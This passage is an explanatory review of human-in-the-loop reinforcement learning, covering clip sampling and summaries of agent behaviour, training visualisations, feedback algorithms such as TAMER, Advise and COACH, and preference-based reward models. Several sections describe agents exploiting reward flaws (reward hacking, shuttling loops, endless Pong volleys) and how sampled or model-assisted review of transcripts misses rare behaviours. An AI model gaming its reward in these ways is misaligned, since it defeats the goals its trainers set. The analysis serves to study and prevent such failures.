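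Other suggestions show that watching hadn't made the learning process clear. One person advised programming the robot to learn from its mistakes, and another advised giving it a goal. Both robots were already learning from a reward function, and the questionnaire had described the rewards before the videos. Hilpert and colleagues argue that teachers need interfaces that let them change the task and the robot as well as give feedback. The answers support the claim that people want to make such changes. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so the answers don't show whether the changes would have helped, or whether people would have kept to their plans once the robot responded.

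### How much ten clips can show

Even a perfect interpreter can only interpret what is in the recordings. Let *p* be the fraction of episodes that contain some behaviour, and let a person watch *n* episodes chosen independently at random. The chance that one episode lacks the behaviour is 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 5% of episodes, a person who watches ten clips has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in 1% of episodes, the chance is about 10%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the person would need to watch 59 clips in the first case and 299 in the second.

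The participants who redesigned the race car began by watching ten videos of the driver. Even if none of the videos had shown a particular fault, the driver could still have had it in about a quarter of its episodes, because a fault that occurs in 26% of episodes has a 5% chance of not appearing in ten random clips.

Following a change is harder than spotting a behaviour once. Suppose a fault is absent from ten clips of an early checkpoint but appears at least once in ten clips of a later one. This is only weak evidence that training introduced or worsened the fault. The pattern would occur about 36% of the time if the fault's rate had risen from 1% to 5% of clips, and 24% of the time if the rate had been 5% all along, so it is only about 1.5 times as likely if the rate rose.

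The formula assumes that the clips are independent and show whole episodes. If neither the policy nor the environment has any randomness, ten runs from the same starting point can be identical and so provide no more evidence than one. A short excerpt may miss the part of the episode where the fault occurs.

The same arithmetic applies to a language-model agent, whose episodes are transcripts. Someone who reads ten transcripts from each of 20 checkpoints reads 200 in total. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of a checkpoint's transcripts, they have a 40% chance of seeing it at that checkpoint. A team could have a second model read many more transcripts and pass on the suspicious ones. Suppose it reads 1,000, ten of which contain the behaviour. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, a person receives 8 real cases and about 20 false alarms. They have about 28 transcripts to read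 instead of 1,000, but two real cases remain hidden, and the person can't tell from the 28 what the hidden cases have in common. Test suites that run on every checkpoint instead set up the situations of interest deliberately.

### Letting an algorithm choose the clips

A person with time for only five clips may learn more from well-chosen ones than from random ones. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that makes this choice with the agent's own Q-values. It gives each state *s* an importance

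I(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*),

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. A state is important if, by the agent's estimates, the worst action there would lead to much less reward than the best one. Missing a motorway exit costs a driver a lot of time, so the exit scores higher than a city street where the next turn would do just as well.

In the experiment, agents of differing skill played a version of Pac-Man. The algorithm ran each agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments, at least 50 steps apart. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including ten after the important moment, so viewers could see what led up to it and what followed. Participants watched summaries of different agents and chose an agent to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to choose the better player from these summaries than from random clips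 or from the first clips of the recording. They also rated these summaries as more helpful.

If the most important moments are all alike, the five clips may show nearly the same thing. Amir and Amir therefore tested a variant that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This variant helped participants even more.

The method makes some rare events easier to find. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of games has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 games, compared with 23% in five. But the importance formula doesn't account for frequency, so someone deciding whether an agent is ready to use can't tell from the summary whether it narrowly escapes a ghost in every game or once in 50.

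The formula also depends on estimates that may be wrong, especially early in training. After the corridor robot's first episode, Q(S1, right) is 0.5 and every other value is 0. The importance of S1 is therefore 0.5 and that of S0 is 0, although the robot has not yet learned which way to go from S0. In a three-cell corridor the surrounding steps would include S0 anyway, but in a much longer one the summary could leave out the steps where the robot has yet to learn the way. Before any learning, every value in the table is 0, so no later moment can displace the first five. The algorithm then returns the opening clips of the recording, as did one of the two methods it outperformed in the experiment.

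Importance also changes as the agent learns. With fully trained values, going right from S1 is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.81, because the robot has learned to recover from a wrong turn. The importance of S1 has fallen from 0.5 to 0.19, although the robot still makes the same choice there. Summaries of two checkpoints may therefore show different situations even where the behaviour hasn't changed. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) reports that summary methods are limited for comparing agents, and proposes summarising the disagreements between two policies. This seems better suited to following training, since two checkpoints from the same run can be compared as two policies.

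Language models usually have no Q-values, so a summary of their behaviour would need a measure of importance other than the formula.

### Displays of a whole training run

A training run produces far more behaviour than anyone can watch. For a two-legged walking robot alone, *ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) logged 15,943 episodes from 15 runs. The usual display for a run is a chart of reward per episode. *ReLVis* argues that this is not enough, because an agent can reach a high score through reward hacking, and scores from runs with different reward functions aren't comparable.

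Saldanha and colleagues' tool compresses the agent's observations into two dimensions and draws each episode as a small curve, called a squiggle. Episodes with similar behaviour tend to have similar squiggles, and clicking on one plays the video. Using the tool, they found that an agent learning to balance a pendulum first needed two swings to get it upright and later learned to do it in one. They also found that a walking robot learned a successful gait and then forgot it, and that many episodes late in training were failures. A designer who saw only one good snapshot of the robot would have had no reason to suspect this. They suggested that a lower learning rate might help.

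The overview of each run contains five example episodes. The tool divides the run into five periods and picks the episode with the median reward from each. This gives a fair picture of ordinary behaviour but leaves out extremes. For example, if 5% of the episodes in a period are falls with the lowest rewards, none of them can be the median. HIGHLIGHTS has roughly the opposite weakness, so the two kinds of summary would complement each other.

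*Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) describes a prototype that links the agent's states, actions and rewards to pictures of what it was doing at each moment. The prototype also maps the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which many off-policy agents learn. This map could reveal that the buffer contains little variety even though the agent now behaves well, which a video of the current policy can't show. Deshpande and Schneider did not report a study with users, and the examples in *ReLVis* come from its developers, so neither work shows that other people would reach the right conclusions with these displays.

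Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) gave their tool, *VISITOR*, to outside users. The researchers also interviewed experts in reinforcement learning and found that they mostly relied on watching videos and on charts of rewards and other measures. *VISITOR* plots the states an agent passes through as points on a map and its episodes as paths between them. One view highlights where the paths of different policies separate.

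Five experts used *VISITOR* to describe how an agent had changed while learning Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must shoot enemies before its oxygen runs out. They had five episodes from each of five checkpoints, from the untrained agent to the finished one. All five independently identified a breakthrough in training. This is encouraging for detecting large changes, but five episodes give only a 23% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of episodes. The experts found the original map hard to interpret and often used the reward chart and pictures of single states instead. After Metz and colleagues added simpler views, four experts rated the view of separating paths 5.5 out of 7 on average. That rating measures how much they liked the view, not whether it led them to correct explanations.

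### Showing how certain the agent is

Some displays show how likely the agent is to take each action. *VISITOR*, for example, can chart the probability of every action in a given state. These probabilities are easy to misread as a measure of how good each action is. A probability of 95% means only that the agent will take the action 95% of the time. Training raises the probability of whatever earns reward, so an agent can become almost certain to choose a behaviour that exploits a flaw in the reward.

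Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024), in *AI2T*, tested a score meant to track correctness more closely. AI2T is an agent that people teach to solve arithmetic problems step by step, so that it can then check students' work. The person demonstrates a solution or two, then poses new problems and marks each step the agent proposes as right or wrong. The agent keeps many possible rules that fit the examples so far. A step's certainty score is near 100% if these rules agree that the step is correct and lower if they disagree, in which case a similar example would help rule some of them out.

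Participants had to decide when the agent had learned enough. Weitekamp and colleagues then tested it on 100 new problems and measured the share of situations in which it allowed every correct next step and no incorrect one. In the first of two studies, the scores appeared only on a diagram of possible solutions. None of the ten participants mentioned them, and those the researchers asked said they hadn't noticed them.

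For the second study, Weitekamp and colleagues also put the scores in a window where participants marked the agent's steps, but did not point them out. The ten participants were nine graduate students and one professional developer of teaching software, so practising teachers might respond differently. Five noticed the scores, and four used them in deciding when to stop. One of the four reported stopping later because of the scores.

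Three of the four participants who used the scores trained agents that were fully correct in both multi-digit addition and fractions, compared with two of the other six. With so few people, this is weak evidence that using the scores helped. If using them had nothing to do with success, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 26% of the time. The fourth participant who used them stopped when the agent's fraction arithmetic was 88.5% complete. Weitekamp and colleagues suggest that this participant, who knew about recent improvements to AI2T, may have expected it to need little training. They acknowledge that a randomised experiment would give stronger evidence.

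In simulations of addition, steps with a score of exactly 100% were correct 99.8% of the time, and steps with a score of 90% or more were correct 93% of the time. One illustration of the interface shows two incorrect steps with scores of 97%. During the first 60 training problems, scores moved in the wrong direction more often than the right one, and participants in the second study used only 9 to 14 problems. But the simulations left out a component that made the agent learn much faster in that study, so the early unreliability may not have affected those participants as much.

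A score also covers only the steps that the agent proposes on the problems people give it. If the agent misses a valid step, no score shows the omission, so the interface asks for any other correct steps before moving on. And if the person never poses a problem with unequal denominators, no low score will reveal that the agent can't solve one. This is the clip-sampling problem again, except that the person chooses the sample. Eight of the ten agents were fully correct where everyone started with the same seven problems, compared with five in fractions, where participants chose every problem themselves.

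An agent can also stop and ask for help. Smith, Gupta and MacLellan (2024), in *Apprentice Tutor Builder*, gave 14 instructors an agent that requests a demonstration when it has no rule for the next step or the instructor has rejected its attempts. Otherwise, it fills in the answer, explains the step in words, and highlights the numbers it used. A request is harder to overlook than a percentage in the corner of a diagram. But if the agent applies a wrong rule, the instructor has to notice the mistake from the answer or the explanation.

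## Rating and advising an agent as it learns

A person watching the corridor robot can also press a button to rate its recent behaviour as good or bad, which is called *evaluative feedback*. The person can instead give *advice* by suggesting what to do next. In both cases, the program often receives only one of two signals, and its learning rule determines how the signal is interpreted. Depending on the interpretation, the same button presses can lead the robot to the goal or keep it in the corridor forever.

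### Ratings as reward

The simplest interpretation treats a rating as extra reward. Thomaz and Breazeal did this in Sophie's Kitchen, a virtual kitchen in which people trained a Q-learning agent. According to *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009), the agent tried to maximise the discounted sum of the person's ratings and the environment's reward, r. In the Q-learning formula, r becomes r + H(s, a), where H(s, a) is the person's rating of action a in state s.

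Suppose that a trainer gives the corridor robot +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, and leaving out the goal's own reward, going straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

Shuttling between S0 and S1 for ever earns

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 − … = (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9.

A robot that maximises this sum never reaches the goal, although the trainer praised every correct step and criticised every wrong one. Putting back the goal's reward of 1 raises the direct route's total to 2.8, which is still slightly too low for the robot to choose it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops *positive reward cycles* and cite earlier research in which these cycles often appeared when agents treated feedback as reward.

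Small changes would break this loop. Without the goal's reward, the direct route earns more than shuttling if the penalty for a step back is larger than about 0.71, or if the discount factor is 0.8, when the direct route earns 1.8 and shuttling about 1.67. But a trainer pressing buttons doesn't know the discount factor and won't do this calculation.

### Extra reward that can't create a loop

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, with 0 for the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

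F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 0 in S0 and 1 in S1. The step from S0 to S1 then earns an extra reward of 0.9, and any step out of S1 brings a penalty of 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the earlier gain. The extra rewards therefore add up to 0 both for shuttling and for going straight to the goal, so the two differ only in the goal's own reward. This *potential-based shaping* can still speed up learning. With a learning rate of 0.5, Q(S0, right) rises to 0.45 after a single step to the right, whereas with the goal's reward alone it stayed at 0 until the second episode.

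People's ratings rarely have this form. For the +1 and −0.5 to fit the formula, the trainer would have to give about 2.1 for the step into the goal and about 0.29 for bumping into the wall at S0, which a person is unlikely to do. A trainer could instead rate the cells and let the program compute the reward for each step.

Another solution is to keep the ratings out of the reward. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compares several ways an agent can use the same rating. In *action biasing*, for example, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B × H(s, a), where B is a weight that shrinks during training. If the agent learns Q from the environment's reward alone, praise for one step can't spread back to earlier steps, and the corridor trainer's ratings simply make the robot more likely to go right.

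### Predicting the trainer's rating

TAMER, which stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, drops the environment's reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that a trainer who praises an action has already considered where it leads, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's rating, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. With a table of predictions, each rating h changes one entry:

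Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ].

If the trainer presses nothing, the agent doesn't update, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or gone home.

Let α = 0.5 and let every prediction start at 0. If the robot goes left from S1 and receives −0.5, Ĥ(S1, left) falls to −0.25. Ĥ(S1, right) is still 0, so the robot goes right next time. Over more episodes, the predictions approach 1 for steps to the right and −0.5 for the step back. The robot goes to the goal because it never adds up the praise that a loop would bring.

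The example also shows why Knox and Stone found that agents often need no random exploration. Criticism lowers the agent's prediction for an action below its predictions for the alternatives, so the agent tries one of them. This depends on the trainer knowing how good the alternatives are. If a trainer praises a mediocre action early on, the agent's prediction for that action rises above 0, and the agent may never try a better one.

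Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people who trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who trained agents for Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gather speed. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group could not program, and nobody learned how the algorithm worked. In Tetris, after two practice runs, the trainers' agents cleared an average of about 66 lines in their third game. The four published algorithms used for comparison had cleared at most five lines by then, but two of them cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. The comparison counts only the agent's games, not the practice runs in which the trainers improved their teaching.

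In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared agents trained by people using TAMER with agents that learned by themselves using a form of SARSA. On average, the TAMER agents did better throughout than SARSA agents tuned for the first three episodes. They beat SARSA agents tuned for 20 episodes only during the first five, and then the two were comparable. The benefit depended on the trainer, and agents with the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the SARSA agents tuned for 20 episodes.

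### Ratings as evidence about the right action

A button press can also count as fallible evidence about which action is best. In the method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, call Advise, the person labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. Let Δ(s, a) be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that an action has received. If each state has only one best action, the probability that it is a is proportional to

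C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^D(s, a),

where D(s, a) is the sum of Δ over the other actions in that state.

Suppose C = 0.8, and in S1 the trainer has once labelled going right as "right" and once labelled going left as "wrong". The formula gives 0.8 × 0.2⁻¹ = 4 for going right and 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2 = 0.25 for going left, so based on the labels alone, the probability that going right is best is 4/4.25, or 94%. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience and rescales them. If its experience had misleadingly given going right only a 30% chance of being best, the combined figure would be 87%. The sizes of the trainer's +1 and −0.5 no longer matter, and the agent can't accumulate praise by repeating a loop.

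Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, which let them control how often it gave feedback and how often it was wrong. They scored each method so that 0 meant no improvement over learning without the teacher. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the next-best method scored 0.58 and 0.16. With labels that were correct only 55% of the time, Advise scored about 0 in Pac-Man, while the alternatives scored between −0.33 and −2.87. But action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time.

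In the tests with poor teachers, Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings chosen for a perfect teacher. But a designer wouldn't know a human trainer's C in advance. If the designer sets it to 0.9, Advise counts each label as odds of 9 to 1, even though the odds should be only about 1.2 to 1 for a trainer who is right 55% of the time.

The formula also leaves out silence, which can be informative. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as communication that depends on the trainer's teaching strategy, and some trainers use a lack of feedback as a signal. For instance, if a trainer criticises 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones, silence follows 20% of wrong steps and 90% of right ones. Silence is then 4.5 times as likely after a right step as after a wrong one, so an agent that discards it loses much of what the trainer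 communicates.

### Ratings relative to current behaviour

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer rates the same action the same way throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without walking through green ones, rating each step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, some saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, some an "alright" dog that took a detour, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

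| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same in all three groups, but people tended to praise it only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior. This is only one step in one task, but the difference between the bad dog and the others is clear enough to undermine the assumption that ratings are fixed.

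MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following policy π. V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward for following π from state s.

Suppose a robot always goes right from S0 but goes right from S1 only half the time. If the only reward comes from the goal, V(S1) is about 0.84. Going right from S1 is worth 1, so its advantage is 0.16. Once the robot always goes right, V(S1) rises to 1, so the advantage of going right falls to 0 and that of going left is −0.19. A trainer who rates by advantage therefore stops praising an action once the robot has learned to take it reliably, but still criticises the robot when it lapses.

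Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating f directly as an estimate of the advantage. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s),

where the last term is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. Positive ratings move the policy in that direction and negative ratings move it the other way. Suppose that the robot goes right from S1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), that θ = 0, and that α = 1. If it goes right and receives +1, the probability rises from 50% to 62%. If it goes left and receives −0.5, the probability rises to 56%. The corridor trainer's ratings thus lead the robot to the goal under COACH too.

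A rating of 0 leaves a COACH policy unchanged, so the trainer can gradually stop giving ratings. Reducing praise over time is riskier with TAMER, because each smaller rating lowers the rating that the agent predicts for the action. That prediction can then fall below the one for a worse action that the trainer praised earlier, and the agent can unlearn the better action. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of this from their work with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that they trained with COACH to perform five behaviours.

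According to MacGlashan and colleagues, COACH would converge to a local optimum if trainers provided exact advantages. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback expresses an advantage, a reward or a judgement about the policy. They proved that a variant called E-COACH converges for all three, which is useful because a designer can't be sure which kind of feedback a new trainer will give.

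### Presses that arrive late

Each of these formulas requires matching the person's rating to the action they were rating. Suppose the robot steps from S0 to S1 and immediately steps back. If the praise for the first step arrives during the second, a program that credits the current action rewards the robot for going the wrong way.

TAMER spreads each rating over several recent steps. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's delay in pressing the button, and each step's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was rating that step. For a step that lasted from u to v seconds before the press, the share is the integral of the delay's density f(x) from u to v. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used steps of about 0.15 seconds and assumed a delay uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the press comes just as a step ends, the four latest steps,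 starting with the newest, receive 0%, 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% of the credit. The agent then compares the rating with its prediction for this weighted mixture of steps and corrects the prediction.

COACH shifts each rating back by a fixed number of steps, d. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions in which older ones fade:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a|s), with a and s taken from d steps ago, and then θ ← θ + α f e.

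With λ = 0.5, the action from d steps ago counts fully, the one before it counts half, and the one before that a quarter. The trainer can choose between traces that fade at different speeds, for instance using a slow-fading one to praise a whole manoeuvre.

The right delay depends on the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to deep neural networks, reports that the original COACH researchers used a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds. In its own experiments, a delay of one step, just over a second, worked. Griffith and colleagues left the problem to future work, and their simulated teacher labelled each action without delay.

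### What people mean when they praise

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a virtual animal-training task to find out what people expect a learner to do with feedback. They compared two models of the teacher. In one, the teacher expects the learner to maximise reward, and in the other, the teacher expects it to take feedback as a comment on its action. People rated isolated actions in the first experiment and a learner that changed over time in the second. Both experiments supported the model in which feedback is a comment. A later paper by largely the same group, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), states this conclusion in its title. On this evidence, the corridor loop is the fault of a learning rule that adds up comments as if they were reward, rather than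 the trainer's mistake.

People also seem to praise more readily than they criticise. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) attribute this finding to Thomaz and Breazeal and report that Knox and Stone later confirmed it. Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives +1 for every good step but gives −1 for only half of the bad ones. A step back then receives −0.5 on average, which is enough to create the loop even though +1 and −1 look balanced.

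Bignold and colleagues found that 66% of their participants' ratings were positive, with individuals ranging from 57% to 100%. They took anything above 50% as a sign of bias, but an unbiased trainer would also give 66% positive ratings to an agent that was right 66% of the time. Measuring the bias therefore requires comparing the ratings with the agent's actions.

Trainers' standards may shift as well. Knox, Fasel and Stone conjecture that people accept a range of behaviour as good enough, and that this range may widen if they get bored and shrink if the agent does better than expected. A falling rating could then mean either that the agent has got worse or that the trainer now expects more.

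### Advice about the next action

Advice often affects learning by changing which action the agent takes. If a person advises the corridor robot to go right from S0 and the robot does so, Q-learning updates as usual from the environment's reward. That reward is 0, so Q(S0, right) doesn't change, whereas a rating added to the reward would have changed it immediately. The advice helps by bringing the robot closer to the goal, where it can learn something.

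Advice can also direct the agent's attention without naming an action. In Sophie's Kitchen, users could point out an object on the screen, and the agent would take actions that led to it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that this requires a model of the environment, since the agent has to work out how to reach the object. Giving advice also requires the person to know more than giving a rating does.

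Bignold and colleagues compared rating with advising in a study of 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. Ten rated the agent's last action in Mountain Car, and ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next. Each student first heard the best strategy, then trained a Q-learning agent for one episode, with half a second to respond at each step. The agent always took the advised action, so advising it came close to overriding it.

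Students who gave advice gave input in more than twice as many steps as students who gave ratings (p = 0.037), and their input was about twice as accurate (p < 0.001). The evidence is weaker that advisers responded to a larger share of the available steps (p = 0.11) and thought the agent followed them better (p = 0.1146). Bignold and colleagues count both results as significant only because they set the threshold at 0.1146, the exact value of the second result, instead of the usual 0.05. The agent also obeyed every instruction, so the advisers had good reason to say it followed them.

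The large difference in accuracy may have more to do with timing than with knowledge. In Mountain Car, the best action is usually the same from one moment to the next, so "accelerate left" is probably still good advice if it arrives a step late. Early in training, the agent's actions are close to random, so a late rating of "wrong" often gets applied to a different action from the one the person meant. Bignold and colleagues propose this explanation and support it with their finding that advice was least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. Spreading ratings over earlier steps, as TAMER does, might have narrowed the gap.

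Bignold and colleagues also cite Griffith and colleagues as showing that agents learn faster from advice than from ratings. But the policy-shaping experiments compared ways of using ratings, since every method received the same "right" and "wrong" labels after the action. Bignold and colleagues did not set out to compare how well their own agents learned. The evidence for advice in these studies is therefore about how people gave it, and doesn't show that it produced better policies.

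### A learned stand-in for the trainer

Any of these methods can use up the trainer's patience. In Yu and colleagues' tests with people, even one run of a small Pac-Man game took about an hour and a half on average. The researchers set the default share of steps with human input to 1%. A program that learns to imitate the trainer could keep giving input after the person leaves.

*GUIDE* (2024) works in this way. While watching, the trainer continuously rates the agent between −1 and 1, and so can mark a disastrous move lower than a slightly clumsy one. The agent adds this rating to a reward that the environment provides only at the end of the task. During this time, a second network, the simulator, learns to predict the trainer's rating from the state and action. When the trainer leaves, the simulator supplies the ratings and training continues.

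*GUIDE* again treats ratings as reward, because a reward at the end can influence the agent's earlier steps only if the agent looks ahead. The corridor calculation therefore applies to it in principle, although a time limit on each episode would cap the reward the agent could collect by looping.

The simulator adds a further difficulty because it learns from ratings given while the agent was still performing poorly. MacGlashan and colleagues' participants tended to praise the detour after seeing a dog perform badly and to criticise it after seeing a dog perform well. A simulator trained on ratings of the badly performing dog would learn to praise detours and keep doing so even once the dog had mastered the shortest path, whereas a person who had stayed would have changed their ratings. The designer could bring the trainer back from time to time and compare fresh ratings with the simulator's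 predictions.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) keeps the real-time ratings but converts them into preferences between pieces of behaviour, which the agent learns from. This could help if a trainer becomes stricter over time, because two ratings given within the same minute can still be in the right order even if their absolute values have drifted.

### Experts who check a language model's ratings

A language model can supply ratings from the beginning, leaving people to check the doubtful ones. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, tried this with agents that control simulated electricity grids. The agent sets the output and voltage of generators each hour, aiming to keep costs low without overloading lines or breaking other limits. Its usual reward covers costs and violations. The language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, adds a score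 based on written operating rules, some of which are hard to turn into formulas. The reward for each step is

r = β r_env + α Φ,

where r_env is the usual reward, Φ is the language model's score, and β and α are weights. The program requests a new score only at intervals and reuses the latest one in between.

An expert reviews a summary of recent training when something looks wrong, such as violations that keep recurring or a score that doesn't match what happened on the grid. The expert can correct the current score or rewrite the instructions the language model uses to score later steps. Tu and colleagues describe cases where the model underestimated how severe a violation was.

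They trained agents on two standard test grids, with 30 and 118 connection points, then tested the finished policies on ten simulated days each.

| | Violation rate, 30-point grid | Mean cost, 30-point grid | Violation rate, 118-point grid | Mean cost, 118-point grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward only | 7.41% | 577 | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| With language-model scores | 4.26% | 555 | 9.33% | 142,000 |
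| With expert checking | 2.53% | 613 | 8.29% | 178,000 |

Expert checking produced the fewest violations on both grids, but operating costs were about 10% higher on the smaller grid and 25% higher on the larger one than with the language model alone. Tu and colleagues call this a limited economic sacrifice, which seems generous for the larger grid. On that grid, the one-point fall in violations is also smaller than the standard deviation of either result. All the experiments used a single random seed, so another training run could change the size of the differences and perhaps the ranking of the methods. Tu and colleagues don't report how many reviews the experts did, so the benefit per hour of expert time is unknown.

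The corrections may also affect less of the training than the design suggests. The agent learns from a replay buffer, where each past step keeps the reward it received at the time. An expert's correction changes the current score or later ones, but the published algorithm doesn't rescore what is already in the buffer. The buffer can hold 200,000 steps and training lasts only 50,000, so no steps are discarded. If the language model misjudged a violation early in training, the agent could still be learning from that mistake at the end. Rescoring the stored steps after each correction would fix this, but it would require more calls to the language model.

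## Comparing behaviours before and during training

A trainer can also watch two pieces of behaviour and say which is better, a judgement called a *preference*. People can compare recordings, so a team can collect all its preferences before training starts or keep collecting them as the agent changes. If both schedules use the same number of preferences, comparing their results shows whether human input needs to continue during training.

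### From pairs of clips to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players that never received the true reward. Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to earn more reward from a reward model.
2. The program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't compare them.
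3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers so far.

The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's total, R. The *Bradley–Terry formula* turns two totals into the probability that the person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how likely one is to beat the other. If R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. Suppose the person picks B. The program measures its error as −log P for the person's answer, which is 1.31 here and would have been 0.31 if they had picked A. To reduce the error, it lowers A's total and raises B's. If it could change the totals directly, with a step size of 0.5, each would move by 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37, to 1.63 and 1.37, and A's predicted chance would fall to 57%.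 In practice, the program changes the parameters of a neural network, so one answer also affects the predictions for similar clips that nobody has judged.

Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each clip and discard the pairs that people can't compare. They also assume that 10% of answers are random, which limits the influence of mistakes. To choose questions, they train three reward models and ask about the pairs for which the models' predictions differ most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

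"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because it found that people compared behaviours more consistently than they scored them. In the robot tasks, comparisons also trained the reward model much better than scores did, even when the scores came from the true reward function. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### Asking every question at the start

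With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. The Atari agents had 5,500 comparisons per game and learned substantially in most games, but often fell short of agents trained on the true score. People typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took them between 30 minutes and five hours. Christiano and colleagues also taught a robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

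These runs spread the questions throughout training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and the program asked the rest at a gradually falling rate. To test whether the later questions mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with all the questions asked at the beginning. Here they replaced the people with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward, so the result could not be due to tired or inconsistent trainers.

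The agents performed poorly when all the questions came at the start. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the agent encountering different situations as it learns. An untrained Pong player probably misses many balls and wins few points. Clips of its play can teach the reward model that missing the ball is bad, but they contain little about how to win. The policy then improves until it reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover, where it maximises reward predictions that people haven't checked.

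The same thing can happen in the three-cell corridor. Suppose none of the early clips show the robot entering the goal, and the person prefers clips in which it moves from S0 to S1. The reward model might then give 1 for entering S1 and 0 for everything else. The robot learns to shuttle between S0 and S1, as it did with the designer's bonus for entering S1, even though the person answered every question correctly. Shuttling earns a predicted 5.3, compared with 1 for walking straight to the goal.

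If the questions continue, the person will see clips of the shuttling and will prefer any clip in which the robot wanders into the goal. Each such answer raises the predicted reward for entering the goal. Once that reward passes about 4.7, with the reward for S1 still at 1, walking to the goal becomes the better policy.

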